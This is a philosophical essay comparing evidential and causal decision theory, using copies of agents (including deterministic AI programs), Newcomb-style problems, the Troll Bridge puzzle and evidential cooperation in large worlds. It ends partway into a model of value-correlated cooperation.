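Joyce rejects the requirement that these probabilities stay constant, and so still regards Newcomb problems as trouble for Jeffrey's theory. Exact copies raise another difficulty, because if neither body ever slips, p is 1 and q is 0 for every c strictly between 0 and 1, so the probabilities do stay constant. Jeffrey allows for the corresponding case in Newcomb's problem and says that taking one box is then preferable up to the moment of decision, though he finds it hard to believe that such a case could occur. In the slip model, the probabilities linking your decision to your copy's performance are constant too, at 0.99 and 0.01. By Jeffrey's test, you would be treating your decision as a cause of what your copy does, which few people on either side would accept.

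### Models of deliberation

Neither Eells nor Jeffrey said exactly how an agent gets from her first thoughts to the final state. Skyrms, and later Huttegger, modeled this process for Newcomb's problem, where taking one box corresponds to paying. The agent tracks how likely she is to take both boxes. Her choice and the money are correlated, so a change in this probability changes her estimate of where the money is. That may change which act looks better, and therefore what she expects to do.

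Skyrms assumed that the agent becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently has the higher expected utility, and that her confidence stops changing when the two are equal. He also assumed that the evidential link shrinks smoothly to zero as she becomes certain of either act. If she starts out undecided, the link is strong and she moves toward taking one box. As she becomes more confident, the link weakens until the two acts have equal expected utility, and she stops there. She is then almost sure that she will take one box, but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She ends up certain of taking both boxes only if she starts out nearly certain of it.

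The slip model, with performances as the options, behaves the same way. If an EDT agent's initial probability of paying is between about 0.5% and 99.5%, it rises until it reaches 99.5%, where d is 1/3 and she is indifferent. If it starts below 0.5%, she becomes certain that she will keep her dollar. So Eells's process of repeated recalculation doesn't reliably lead an EDT agent to the act that CDT recommends.

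Eells replied with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to act and so avoids staying undecided. Huttegger objects that urgency is not part of the agent's preferences about the outcomes, so an agent who needs it is following a new theory rather than EDT. He also thinks it is unclear whether urgency would push her toward taking both boxes instead of one.

His own model changes Skyrms's second assumption. The agent now updates the probability that she takes both boxes and the probabilities of finding the million given each act. The two conditional probabilities move toward each other as she learns about her own attitudes, however sure she is of what she will do, and once they meet they stay together. She may lean toward one box at first. But when she reaches the point where Skyrms's agent stops, her act is still correlated with the money, so she has reason to keep thinking. The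 link then weakens a little more, taking both boxes looks better, and she eventually becomes certain of taking both. This can happen even if the two probabilities never meet, as long as the link becomes weak enough for her to start favoring the other act. For the button, the link has to fall below 1/3.

The link shrinks because Huttegger assumes that the agent expects her act and the money to be independent by the end of deliberation. He doesn't claim that this always happens. Deliberation may go in circles without producing information, or the agent may think that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does. In the second case, he argues, she doesn't see herself as acting with integrity, by which he means acting purely on her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she endorses. He concludes that EDT and CDT agree in Newcomb's problem for agents who act with integrity,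 and may disagree for those who expect some hidden influence on their choice.

Lewis had objected that a theory of rational choice should also guide people who are only partly rational and don't fully know their own minds. Huttegger answers that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories, and that CDT is demanding too, since its followers must weigh every relevant causal hypothesis. Armendt's example is a harder case for Huttegger. An otherwise rational agent believes that space aliens influence her choice in a random 1% of her decisions, and she can't tell which. She can't be sure that any given choice is wholly her own, but it would be odd to say that decision theory offers her no guidance in the other 99%.

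Copies raise a further problem, because you and your copy match through shared reasoning, without needing any hidden influence. While that reasoning is unfinished, you can act with full integrity and still have a high d. In the slip model, d depends only on c and the chance of a slip, so learning more about your attitudes can't lower d unless you also become surer of the reasoning's output. Skyrms's assumption fits such copies better than Huttegger's.

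Skyrms also proved that no model of this sort can bring evidential and causal values together from every starting point if deliberation is coherent and continuous. He considered an agent who is certain that a friendly demon has correctly predicted her choice and will reward her for it. She gives a mismatch between choice and prediction probability zero. If deliberation raised that probability, a bettor could get from her, for nothing, a ticket that pays $1 if there is a mismatch, and later sell it back to her at a profit. So if her beliefs are coherent, she must stay certain of a match throughout. The same is true of an agent who is certain that she and her copy will match. She can't reason her way to a lower d, which stays at 1 for as long as she is unsure what she will do.

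### Where independence is not enough

Even when the agent reaches independence, she may not arrive at the act CDT recommends. Khan tests Huttegger's model on Death in Damascus. Death has predicted whether Tereza will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting in the city he predicted. Survival is worth 10 to her, and fleeing to Aleppo subtracts 1. As soon as she expects to be in one city, the other looks better.

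Tereza is indifferent when the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays and the probability that he is there given that she flees add up to 0.9. Khan thinks it most plausible that the two probabilities move toward each other at the same rate, which would keep their sum constant. If the sum starts above 0.9, Tereza ends up certain that she will stay, and if it starts below 0.9, she ends up certain that she will flee. A deliberating CDT agent with a chance device to pick for her would instead flee with probability 0.474. The EDT agent would reach the same answer only if the two probabilities moved in some other way and at exactly the right speed, which Khan considers forced.

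In Newcomb's problem, the agent is indifferent when the two probabilities differ by a certain amount. However the probabilities converge, their difference must eventually fall below that amount. The same is true of the button example, where an EDT agent is indifferent when p − q is 1/3. Khan's objection therefore doesn't affect the dispute over paying. It does show that the metatickle hasn't reconciled the two theories in general, and it would apply to copies who gain by choosing differently from each other.

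Sobel makes a similar point with an example set in a cinema. You want popcorn but are nearly sure that it has sold out. You believe that a subliminal signal flashes on the screen only when there is popcorn, and that you would go to buy some only if the signal moved you. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn, so if you follow EDT, you lean toward going. This makes you more confident that you will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. Even if going is no longer evidence of popcorn by the end, you firmly believe by then that there is some, so you go. Sobel thinks you should have stayed in your seat. With the button, by contrast, keeping your dollar is better by $1 however likely your copy is to pay, so once d is zero, your beliefs about your copy no longer matter.

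### Can you predict a choice you are still making?

In all these models, the agent has probabilities for her own acts while she is deliberating. Standard decision theory in economics doesn't include such probabilities, and philosophers disagree about whether they make sense or whether deliberation "crowds out" prediction. Huttegger mentions the dispute and assumes that you can have them.

The main worry is circularity. You predict your act by considering which act your reasons favor, then use the prediction as one of those reasons. *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (Gaifman 1999) compares reasoning about one's own choice with the logic of truth, where self-reference leads to paradox. It proposes a principle that rules out paradoxical self-reference and applies it to the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem.

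Skyrms, who uses act probabilities himself, proves that an agent who knows she will choose the act with the best expected effects, after conditioning on whatever she learns, must already be sure that she will choose a ratifiable act. In his example, a mean demon punishes her for whichever act he predicted, with a loss of 50 for one and 100 for the other, and she is certain he is right. Whichever act she supposes she will choose, the other looks better, so neither is ratifiable. She therefore can't consistently have all the self-knowledge that the proof assumes.

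EDT, however, seems to require probabilities for your own acts. *The Logic of Decision* defines the probability of a state given an act as a ratio whose denominator is the probability of the act. *Egan and Agents* adds that to compare your options by EDT, you must treat each one as a serious possibility, including those you will turn down. Skyrms points out that such probabilities are also useful when you make several choices in sequence, because what is now a future consequence will later be an act, and then a fact about the past.

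*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) defends self-prediction by arguing that we often have to predict our own conduct and plan around it, whether that conduct is a compulsion, an accident or something for which we are fully responsible. For example, someone who expects to lose her temper at a meeting can ask a colleague to run it. This seems right, but it mainly supports predictions of later choices. You can predict what you will do at tomorrow's meeting before you decide it, but a metatickle requires you to predict the choice you are making now.

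If you can't have such a forecast, you have no metatickle. You can still say how likely your copy is to pay given your decision, because in the slip model the probability is 0.99 if you decide to pay and 0.01 if you decide to keep your dollar, for any c strictly between 0 and 1. An EDT agent would then pay, so rejecting act probabilities removes one reason for thinking that d is small. If you can have the forecast, even your bodily performance remains useful evidence about a copy who shares all your reasoning until you are nearly certain what you will do. If you become completely certain, the act you have ruled out has probability zero, so d is no longer defined.

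## Third check: knowing the program both copies run

People are rarely certain what they will choose before they choose it, but a program that can read its own source code might be, and it might also know that its copy runs the same code. In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith describes two such agents. In his example, you are a deterministic AI system, meaning that the same program with the same inputs always produces the same act. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, put it far away, and give you both identical inputs: a room, a whiteboard, and some markers. Each of you can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for yourself, and neither of you cares how much the other gets.

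Carlsmith thinks it would be crazy not to send the million. If someone offered you ten million dollars to write something different from what your copy writes on her whiteboard, you would fail however hard you tried. Likewise, either you both send the money or neither of you does. A CDT agent who is 99% sure that her copy will take the thousand calculates that sending is worth $10,000 and taking is worth $11,000. But she knows that if she sends the million, her copy will too, so she should expect to get a million from sending, not $10,000.

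With the button, p is 1, q is 0 and d is 1, so paying is better by $2. But an agent like this could have all the self-knowledge Eells asked for, since its beliefs, desires and way of reasoning are in the code. If it has read the code, it is not obvious what more it could learn about the copy's choice from its own.

### Three things you might know

You might know only that you and your copy run the same program on the same inputs. You might also have read the program without working out what it will output. Or you might know the output.

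| What you know | What could still happen | d | Advantage of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programs and inputs match | Both pay, or both keep | 1 | +$2.00 |
| Also the code, but not its output | Both pay, or both keep | 1 | +$2.00 |
| Also the output | Only what the output dictates | Undefined | Undefined |

To see why reading the code makes no difference by itself, suppose that the program multiplies 347 by 892 and pays if the hundreds digit of the answer is odd. You know exactly how you and your copy will decide, and nothing is left to chance. But unless you have done the multiplication, you should think it about as likely as not that the digit is odd. If you then find that you have paid, you learn that the digit is odd and that your copy pays too. Writing K for the code and its inputs,

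P(copy pays | K) = 0.5, but P(copy pays | you pay, K) = 1.

So K doesn't screen off your choice from hers. A hint wouldn't do it either. If a friend who is good at arithmetic says the digit is odd, you might become 90% sure that your copy will pay. But she will still certainly pay if you do and certainly keep her dollar if you don't, so d remains 1 until you are completely sure of the answer. (It is 309,524, so you both pay.)

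Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of ignorance. It assigns probability 1 to every logical consequence of what you are certain of, so anyone certain of the code would already be certain of the digit. This assumption is called logical omniscience, and no real agent satisfies it. An EDT agent who knows her code can still compare her options only if she assigns probabilities to the results of calculations she hasn't finished. Uncertainty about such results is called logical uncertainty.

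Carlsmith makes a similar point about time. Suppose the authorities copied you on Monday and you choose on Friday. Your program's output on Friday's inputs was already fixed on Monday, though perhaps nobody had computed it. After choosing, you could run an old copy, untouched since Monday, and watch it do the same thing. Your choice was still evidence of that output, because you didn't already know what it was.

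An agent that follows EDT runs a program more complicated than multiplication, which works out the expected utility of each act and outputs the better one. Taylor, in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, explains why such an agent would find it hard to work out its output in advance. To condition on its act, it would have to construct all the possible worlds, each of which contains a copy of the agent running the same calculation. Without some way of settling on a consistent answer, the calculation never ends. So the agent usually learns its output by finishing its deliberation.

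There are sometimes shortcuts, though. The formula 3d − 1 is enough to show that an EDT agent with an exact copy pays, and an agent that knows it follows EDT can use the formula as easily as we can. Before paying, it may therefore already be certain that it will. This is a problem only if the agent then compares its options again using what it now knows, instead of just paying.

### When you already know the output

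The second check ended with the case where you are certain that you will pay. Keeping your dollar then has probability zero, so d is undefined. For any agent who is certain of her output, the expected utility of the other act is undefined too. Seeing the template record, by contrast, lowered d to zero but left both acts possible.

Soares and Fallenstein point out that this happens in any deterministic setting if the agent's description of the setting is accurate enough, because every act the agent won't take then has probability zero. In *EDT vs CDT 2*, Christiano (2018) calls the problem an important argument for CDT, one he had left out of his earlier defense of EDT.

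You can't work out the missing number by logic alone. Suppose you know that you and your copy will both keep your dollars. If you paid, would she pay? You could argue that she would, because the two of you always match, or equally that she wouldn't, because you know she keeps her dollar. The supposition that you pay contradicts what you know, and anything follows from a contradiction.

Taylor uses the "5 and 10" problem to show what can go wrong. An agent that knows its own source code can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Suppose it is certain that it will take the $5. Conditioning on taking the $10 then gives a meaningless value, and if that value happens to be low, the agent takes the $5, which makes its belief about itself correct. A CDT agent takes the $10, because its expected utilities are always defined. But to evaluate the $5, it has to imagine a world in which a physical law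 fails, and Taylor notes that this failure could itself have important consequences.

The same thing can happen with the button. Two copies who are certain that they will keep their dollars may assign any value to paying. If they assign a low value, they both keep their dollars and observe nothing that shows them their mistake. Two copies who are certain that they will pay could be locked into paying in the same way. Neither pair has learned anything about whether their choices are linked.

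### Leaving room for the other act

One remedy is to give every act a small probability, for example by making the agent occasionally act at random. The conditional expectations are then always defined, but they may not be the ones the agent needs. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two acts. It will take the better one only if a cosmic ray disrupts it, and it would then pay a significant sum to have itself reset. Suppose the acts are taking $5 and taking $10, and a reset costs $50. An agent that expects to take the $5 calculates that taking the $10 would mean a net loss of $40, so it takes the $5. An agent that expects to take the $10 calculates that taking the $5 would mean a net loss of $45, so it takes the $10. In both cases, the agent's expectation gives it a reason to do what it expects.

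With a copy, the location of the fault also matters. Suppose you are certain that the program outputs "pay", and that a ray can hit each machine independently. If you keep your dollar, you learn only that a ray hit your machine. As with the independent slips in the second check, this is no evidence about your copy, so d is zero and EDT, applied to performances, favors keeping your dollar. But an EDT program that reasoned this way would output "keep", so you can't have been right to be certain that it outputs "pay".

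The result is different if the program itself generates the random acts. Computers often generate "random" numbers by applying a fixed rule to a starting value. If you and your copy have the same starting value, you deviate together and d is 1. So before relying on small chances of random action, you need to know whether your copy's random acts match yours.

Taylor's own solution to the 5 and 10 problem uses random action only as a step in the reasoning. She notices that an agent certain of taking the $5 is in an unstable position, because if it gave any probability to taking the $10, it would correctly see that the $10 is better. She therefore imagines an agent that consults an oracle, a device that answers questions about conditional probabilities, such as whether success is more likely given one act than the other. At first every possible set of answers, including mistaken ones, has some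 probability, so no act is ruled out. Taylor then makes the mistaken answers rarer and keeps only the beliefs that the agent can reach as a limit as this happens. She proves that such beliefs exist and that an agent holding any of them takes the $10.

This makes it possible to evaluate an act the agent is certain not to take. But Taylor leaves open what happens when several such agents interact, the case that matters for copies. If you and your copy consulted one oracle and got the same answers, your rare mistakes would match, so d would stay at 1 all the way to the limit, whereas it would stay at 0 if you consulted separate oracles whose mistakes were independent.

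Some philosophers, including Alan Hájek, treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio, so the probability of B given A can exist even when A has probability zero. An agent certain that she will pay could then still believe that if she kept her dollar, her copy would too. But she would need a reason to believe this rather than the opposite, and changing the definition doesn't give her one.

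### Stopping before you know

The agent could instead avoid proving what it will do. The usual method is the chicken rule, under which the agent immediately performs any act it proves it won't perform. If its logic is consistent, it can never find such a proof, because finding one would make the conclusion false. Demski's *Troll Bridge* treats the rule as closely related to random action. In one variant, the agent performs any act to which it assigns a probability below some small threshold. This is much like occasionally acting at random, except that the agent's own probabilities trigger the deviation.

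The chicken rule suits exact copies well. It is part of the program they share, so if it triggers in one, it triggers in both, and d is still 1. It also keeps them in the position of someone who knows the code but hasn't finished the calculation.

But that ignorance can be expensive. In the blackmail case from the first check, only knowing in advance whether it would pay could have broken the link between the agent's payment and the scandal. An agent that follows the chicken rule can't know this, so it pays the $100 million.

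### Are only logical links left?

Suppose an agent remains uncertain what it will decide but takes into account everything else it knows about its own thinking. If that includes its cravings, beliefs and habits of reasoning, its decision is no longer evidence about whether it has the chewing-gum gene. The agent still doesn't know what its program outputs given these inputs. That output is a logical fact, and it also determines what an exact copy does.

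Some people conclude that an EDT agent with full self-knowledge is influenced only by logical links. The same would be true of an agent who followed logical CDT, a version of CDT that treats the output of her program as a cause of everything that depends on it. Both agents chew the gum and pay an exact copy. This claim differs from Huttegger's, which concerned ordinary CDT.

Demski defended a version of the claim in a series of posts. He writes in *CDT=EDT?* that he began in 2017 by examining his reasons for thinking decision theory needs causality, and found grounds to reject them all. He also found that EDT doesn't always give the expected results in problems like Newcomb's. Your act is evidence about something only if that thing carries information about your act that you don't already have. Suppose a predictor is right 80% of the time because she has seen your answers to a personality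 test. If you have seen them too and know what they indicate, an EDT agent in your place takes both boxes. If she has run your whole program, she knows something you don't, and an EDT agent takes only one box.

Carlsmith suggests you could try to design a version of EDT that takes account of everything that influences its decisions, so that the tickle defense always works, though he isn't sure how. But he thinks that the closer you get to this, the harder it is to tell EDT from CDT. Some people accept this, even if it means defecting against a deterministic twin. Carlsmith is interested in EDT largely because it recommends cooperating in that case, so for him such a version would lose much of its appeal.

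The distinction between knowing the code and knowing its output removes some of this tension. An agent can know every influence on its decision and still not know the result. In that case its d with an exact copy is 1, so it pays, unlike an ordinary CDT agent. If it also knows the result, EDT doesn't imply that it should keep its dollar, because it has no alternative action left to compare.

To separate EDT from logical CDT, you would want a logical fact that influences both your decision and something that shouldn't matter to it, but such a fact is hard to find. Suppose an unknown law of physics affects both how much people like gum and how many planets there are, and the law's prior probability depends on a piece of mathematics nobody has worked out. The law affects your decision through evolution, which gave you your tastes and impulses. Once you know those, chewing gum tells you nothing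 more about the mathematics or the planets, though it might otherwise seem to be evidence about both.

You could also imagine that you usually follow your conclusion but sometimes act on an impulse that is correlated with the number of planets. Ahmed's reply about slips of the hand applies here too. You are deciding what to conclude, and your conclusion isn't correlated with the impulse.

A case with a shared calculation is harder. Suppose a stranger wins a prize if the hundreds digit of 347 × 892 is odd, and you will pay if it is odd. Your act is evidence about the prize, but on logical CDT you hold the prize fixed, because the digit doesn't depend on your output. A defender can answer that an agent whose act depends only on a digit isn't choosing by EDT. If the digit mattered to an EDT agent's decision, for example because it set the size of her payoff, she would work it out before comparing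 her options. Her choice would then give her no further evidence about the prize. This answer seems right for an agent who has time to finish the multiplication. If she has to choose sooner, her guess about the digit affects her choice, but she can know her guess.

The blackmail case is a better counterexample, and Carlsmith, who discusses a version with termites, thinks it is a solid objection to EDT. An EDT agent pays, but a logical CDT agent refuses, because whether there is a scandal doesn't depend on its program. A defender might say that an agent with complete self-knowledge would know whether it was going to pay. But then one of its acts has probability zero, and EDT can't agree with anything about that act.

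So the two theories agree about exact copies but not about everything. Demski claimed agreement only for the cases he thought should matter most, and his arguments apply only to acts with a nonzero probability. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, he says he had trusted the view mostly because there were so few other proposals for reasoning about logical facts. He has since said that he no longer endorses the post's direction, though he stands by most of its specific observations.

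In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment distinguishes cases that support CDT from cases that support EDT without appealing to logical causes. He thinks that Newcomb cases support CDT but that some of Ahmed's examples support EDT. On his account, you evaluate an act by considering possible worlds in which you perform it and which match the actual world in every fact your decision doesn't causally affect. You therefore follow EDT on the assumption that those facts determine your act, and CDT otherwise. Exact deterministic twins seem to call for EDT, because the program and its inputs were fixed before either twin chose.

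### A logical link that seems misleading

Even if self-knowledge left only logical links, an agent might be wrong to act on some of them. *Troll Bridge* tests this, based on results that Demski credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it doesn't cross. If it crosses for a dumb reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

In the version for EDT, the agent is certain of everything it can prove. It follows a chicken rule on which it crosses if it gives crossing probability zero, and stays if it gives staying probability zero. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher expected utility, and stays if there is a tie. Crossing because of the chicken rule counts as a dumb reason. The agent can then reason as follows:

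1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to −10, and suppose I cross anyway.
2. I would then expect −10 from crossing, so I can't have crossed because it looked better. I must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to −10.
4. So if I can prove that crossing leads to −10, then it does lead to −10.

According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S" can also prove S. The agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to −10, so it doesn't cross. This is true no matter how unlikely it thinks it is that its logic is faulty, and it would be true even if the explosion reduced its score by only a millionth of a point.

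Demski calls this "the real smoking lesion". A hidden defect would both make the agent cross and cause the explosion, so the agent treats crossing as a sign of the defect and doesn't cross. But here the link between crossing and the defect is logical and the agent knows its own code, so the kind of self-knowledge Eells described doesn't help.

One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because you should not cross if crossing would show that you are inconsistent. Demski replied with a comparison to chess, where you have to work out what a move leads to before you can judge whether it would be insane. If you begin by assuming that you would be insane to make the move, you might avoid a good move only because you expect to avoid it. This seems right, and it makes the agent's mistake much like the one in the cosmic-ray case.

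Random exploration doesn't solve the problem, because the troll can punish that too. One kind of learning agent might cross safely many times, then find the proof and stop. Dropping the chicken rule isn't an easy fix either, because the agent could then reject good acts because of proofs that it won't perform them. Demski thinks such proofs are much more common.

*Troll Bridge* doesn't show that EDT and logical CDT disagree, because we don't know what logical CDT recommends at the bridge. Working that out would require a satisfactory theory of what would follow if a program had a different output, and nobody has one. The paper also doesn't weaken the case for paying an exact copy, because if your logic is inconsistent, your copy's is too, whereas a cosmic ray might hit only one machine.

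### What does your self-knowledge cover?

Someone who knows both the inputs to her reasoning and the procedure it follows can still learn from her choice what an exact copy will do. Knowing the inputs, such as a craving or a mood, only lets her discount any link between the two choices that runs through them. So if she says her choice is no evidence about a copy's because she knows her own reasoning, it matters whether she means the inputs, the procedure or the result.

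If they claim to know the result, it matters how they found out. They may have finished deliberating, in which case they have already taken the link into account or failed to. If they are relying on a forecast, they need to know whether it could be wrong, and whether the error would be in their own machine or in the program they share with the copy. If the forecast couldn't be wrong, they will do what it predicts, as Carlsmith points out.

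## Fourth check: whether a difference in what the copies saw matters

If you and an exact copy have the same inputs, d stays at 1 until you know what the program will output. But two agents in separate rooms rarely have exactly the same inputs. Your lamp may be on while your copy's is off, or your instructions may be in Times New Roman and your copy's in Arial, as in an example of Oesterheld's. A program can output "pay" for one input and "keep" for another, so running the same code no longer guarantees that you will both make the same choice.

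Most of what you see has no bearing on what you do, though. You would have the same reasons for paying, or for keeping your dollar, in either typeface. To find out whether a difference matters, you can go through these steps:

1. List the reasons that you or your copy might act on. If the difference doesn't come into any of them, ignore it.
2. If it does, describe each situation from the inside, using "my own" and "the other's" in place of names, colors and sides. If the two descriptions are now the same, the difference is symmetrical and the link survives.
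3. If one of you still has a reason that the other lacks, estimate how likely it is to change what that agent does, and recalculate d.

Here is how three differences come out:

| Your room | Copy's room | Reasons | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter in Times New Roman | Letter in Arial | Neither of you reasons from the typeface | Unchanged |
| The left button pays | The right button pays | The same, with the sides swapped | Unchanged, if you compare paying with paying |
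| Paying costs $1 | Paying costs $4 | She has a reason to keep her money that you lack | d = 0 |

In the last case, paying would cost your copy $4 and return at most $3, so she keeps her money whatever you do. A lamp could belong in any row. If nothing depends on it, the lamp makes no difference, like the typeface. If a dark lamp means that paying costs $4, and your copy knows this, your choice is no longer evidence about hers.

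The first step is incomplete, because things you don't reason from can still affect you. A flickering lamp might give your copy a headache and make her careless. You can allow for this in the third step by including a small chance that the difference changes her choice.

### Reasons your copy doesn't have

The procedure depends on the first check's rule that if you do something only because of X, your act is no evidence about agents who don't know or care about X. Suppose a lit lamp means a $2 bonus for paying, and only your lamp is lit. You now gain $1 by paying, whatever your copy does. If you pay only for the bonus, you shouldn't expect her to pay too, since she has no bonus to collect. You could still ask yourself what you would have done if your lamp had been unlit. The answer would be evidence about her, but you can't infer it from the fact that you paid.

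Oesterheld applies the rule to cooperation. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called cooperating because others reason as you do "superrationality". If you cooperate for this reason with 19 people who mock superrationality whenever they can, you have no grounds to expect them to cooperate back.

The rule also shows how to describe an act when two situations differ. In another of Oesterheld's examples, you see your friend Anna hurt her right arm. She bandages it with her left hand and calls a doctor, who comes and examines the right arm. A few days later, you see Bob hurt his left arm. After seeing only Anna's case, you expect Bob to bandage his left arm with his right hand, because you know what the bandage was for. You don't expect him to bandage his right arm, or the doctor to go to Anna. Anna knows the bandage's purpose even better than you do. She is trying to stop the bleeding,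 so she doesn't conclude that people in general are likely to put bandages on things.

The same care is needed with the button. If the left button pays in your room and the right button pays in your copy's room, a perfect copy who pays when you do will always press the opposite side. The link is then −1 if you measure it by side, but 1 if you measure it by paying. You get $3 if she pays, whichever side she presses, so the relevant figure is 1.

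Agents can even have different acts to choose from. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to the subject that Chi Nguyen co-wrote, imagines three agents who can't all repay one another directly. They might be copies of a language model whose prompts differ only in the line that tells each one which agent it is. One of them has to choose between clapping her hands and doing nothing. She does best to think of this as giving money or keeping it, since the others will probably think of their own options that way. To illustrate this with the button, suppose three copies are in a ring and each can pay $1 to send $3 to the next. You can't send money to the copy who can send it to you, but if she is likely to pay when you do, paying is still better by 3d − 1.

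### "Cooperate, unless your name is Dennis"

Oesterheld's main example is a donation game, adapted from one that Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people get the same letter, and each must reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect) without contacting the others. A player who sends C gives $2 to each of the other 19, and a player who sends D gets $5 for herself. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. A lone defector gets $43, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. In one version, the letter says that the players are all rational. In another, it says that they all think alike about strange problems like this one.

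One player, Dennis, thinks that if his reasoning settles what all the players do, he would like it to settle on the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", which would bring him $43. But the other players have no reason to care how much Dennis gets. He proposes the rule because it exempts him, and a player called Dana has the same reason to propose "cooperate, unless your name is Dana". Both are following the policy of making an exception for oneself. If all 20 players follow it, they all defect and get $5 each.

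The names are a symmetrical difference, since each player has her own. The difference would be asymmetrical if everyone knew that Dennis would get $100 for defecting instead of $5. He would defect, because cooperating would get him only $38 even if the others were certain to copy him. The other players don't have that reason to defect, so his defection would be no evidence that they will, and he could collect their donations as well as his $100.

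### How much a difference weakens the link

Often you can't tell whether a difference will matter. For illustration, suppose there is a 20% chance that it changes your copy's reasoning and makes her choice independent of yours. Otherwise she does what you do. If s is the probability that she pays when she chooses independently, then

P(copy pays | you pay) = 0.8 + 0.2s,

P(copy pays | you keep) = 0.2s,

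so d is 0.8 and paying is better by $1.40. The value of s drops out, so you don't need to know which way the difference would push her. This assumes that her choice, when the difference matters, doesn't depend on yours. If the difference made her do the opposite of what you do, d would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and paying would be better by $0.80.

In the donation game, a cooperator expects 38p dollars and a defector expects 38q + 5, where p and q are now the probabilities that any other player cooperates. The expected gain from cooperating is 38d − 5, so cooperating is the better choice when d is above 5/38, or about 0.13. The threshold is lower than for the button because your choice is evidence about 19 people.

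Suppose each of the other players differs from you in several ways, and each difference has an independent 20% chance of breaking the link between your choice and theirs.

| Differences | d | Advantage of paying (button) | Advantage of cooperating (donation game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +$2.00 | +$33.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | +$1.40 | +$25.40 |
| 4 | 0.41 | +$0.23 | +$10.56 |
| 5 | 0.33 | −$0.02 | +$7.45 |
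| 10 | 0.11 | −$0.68 | −$0.92 |

With five differences, an EDT agent keeps her dollar at the button but cooperates in the donation game. The 19 links don't have to be equal. Cooperating pays whenever they add up to more than 2.5, so three exact copies among the other players are enough, even if the remaining 16 choose independently and you get nothing in return for the $32 you give them.

A difference can also give your copy a stronger reason not to pay without settling her choice, and the link between your choices then need not be equally strong in both directions. Suppose paying costs you $1 and costs her $1.50. You both use the same reasoning to decide the most you would pay to send $3, and before you finish, any maximum from $0 to $3 seems equally likely. If you find that you pay, the maximum is at least $1, and there is a 75% chance that it is also high enough for her to pay. If you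 find that you don't pay, she certainly doesn't. So d is 0.75 for you. For her it is only 0.67, because if she doesn't pay, there is still a one-in-three chance that you do. Paying is worthwhile for both of you, by $1.25 for you and $0.50 for her.

### Near copies

Differences between the agents themselves can be sorted the same way. Oesterheld mentions a near copy who has forgotten a childhood memory and another who is better at basketball. Neither fact is part of the reasoning about the letter, so he expects the link between the choices to stay strong.

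It is harder to tell whether a difference in values matters. At the button, you want money for yourself and your copy wants it for herself, but this difference is symmetrical. Suppose instead that she is kinder than you and values each dollar you receive at 50 cents. By paying, she loses $1 and gains the equivalent of $1.50, so she pays regardless of what you do. Your choice is then no evidence about hers, so if you follow EDT and care only about your own money, you keep the dollar.

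Oesterheld thinks larger differences in values can also be symmetrical. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering and live in a world where little suffering is left. You can do 1 unit of good by your own values, or 100 by the values of agents elsewhere who care about other things. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art has nearly run out of ways to make her world more interesting, but could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. You both face the same kind of decision, which is whether to give up a little by your own values to do much more by the values of others.

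Near copies may also differ in how far they have thought. Jim Buhler uses himself as an example in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023). On an ambitious day, he would examine how closely his reasoning matched the other player's and work out whether to cooperate. On another day, he would assume their choices were unconnected, decide it wasn't worth checking, and defect. He concludes that even a slightly different version of him may not be linked to him at all.

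This is a good example of Oesterheld's rule, because the result of a calculation is no evidence about someone who never does the calculation. But the link can still matter. Suppose you are doing the calculation, and there is a 50% chance that your copy is too. If she is, she gets the same answer as you, and if not, she keeps her dollar. Then p is 0.5 and q is 0, so paying is better by $0.50. If the chance is only 25%, keeping your dollar is better at the button, but cooperating is still better in the donation game, by $4.50.

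### Weak links to strangers

Oesterheld needs links that reach much further than this. He argues that the universe is probably so large that it contains vast numbers of agents facing similar choices, and that we have reason to cooperate with them although we can never meet. This proposal now goes by the name of evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. He is willing to assume that 99.99% of these agents have no link with us. If a billion remain, and our cooperating makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, we should expect ten million more cooperators. (He doubts that such links matter much between people on Earth, where we usually have better evidence of what others will do.)

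Oesterheld thinks it unlikely that some of the links are negative, meaning that our cooperating would be evidence that other agents defect. If you learned that a randomly chosen agent had thought about the problem and cooperated, you would raise your estimate of how many others do so. There is also a mathematical limit on how negative the links can be on average. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always match. With cooperation scored as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs of n agents can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), which is −1/76 for 20 agents.

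Another objection is that strangers don't have options marked "cooperate" and "defect". *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a companion piece to the introduction by Nguyen, mentions unpublished work arguing that this makes the whole idea irrelevant in practice. The piece replies that agents can choose whether to commit to helping everyone who makes the same commitment, and that this choice looks much the same wherever they are. This is the move from clapping to giving, on a larger scale. It works only if distant agents find the same commitment natural, which the piece acknowledges.

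The most serious objection concerns values. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025), DiGiovanni argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He takes this as a reason to doubt that ECL should change what humans and early AIs do, and probably what advanced superintelligences do too. He later wrote that the argument "basically holds up".

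*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* includes a model that shows why this would matter so much. There are a million agents, and 10,000 of them, including you, share your values. Each agent can either take $1 for its own values or have $3 split evenly among the values of all million agents. The first row below uses the model's figures for how much your choice raises the probability that another agent makes the same choice. The other two rows change only those figures.

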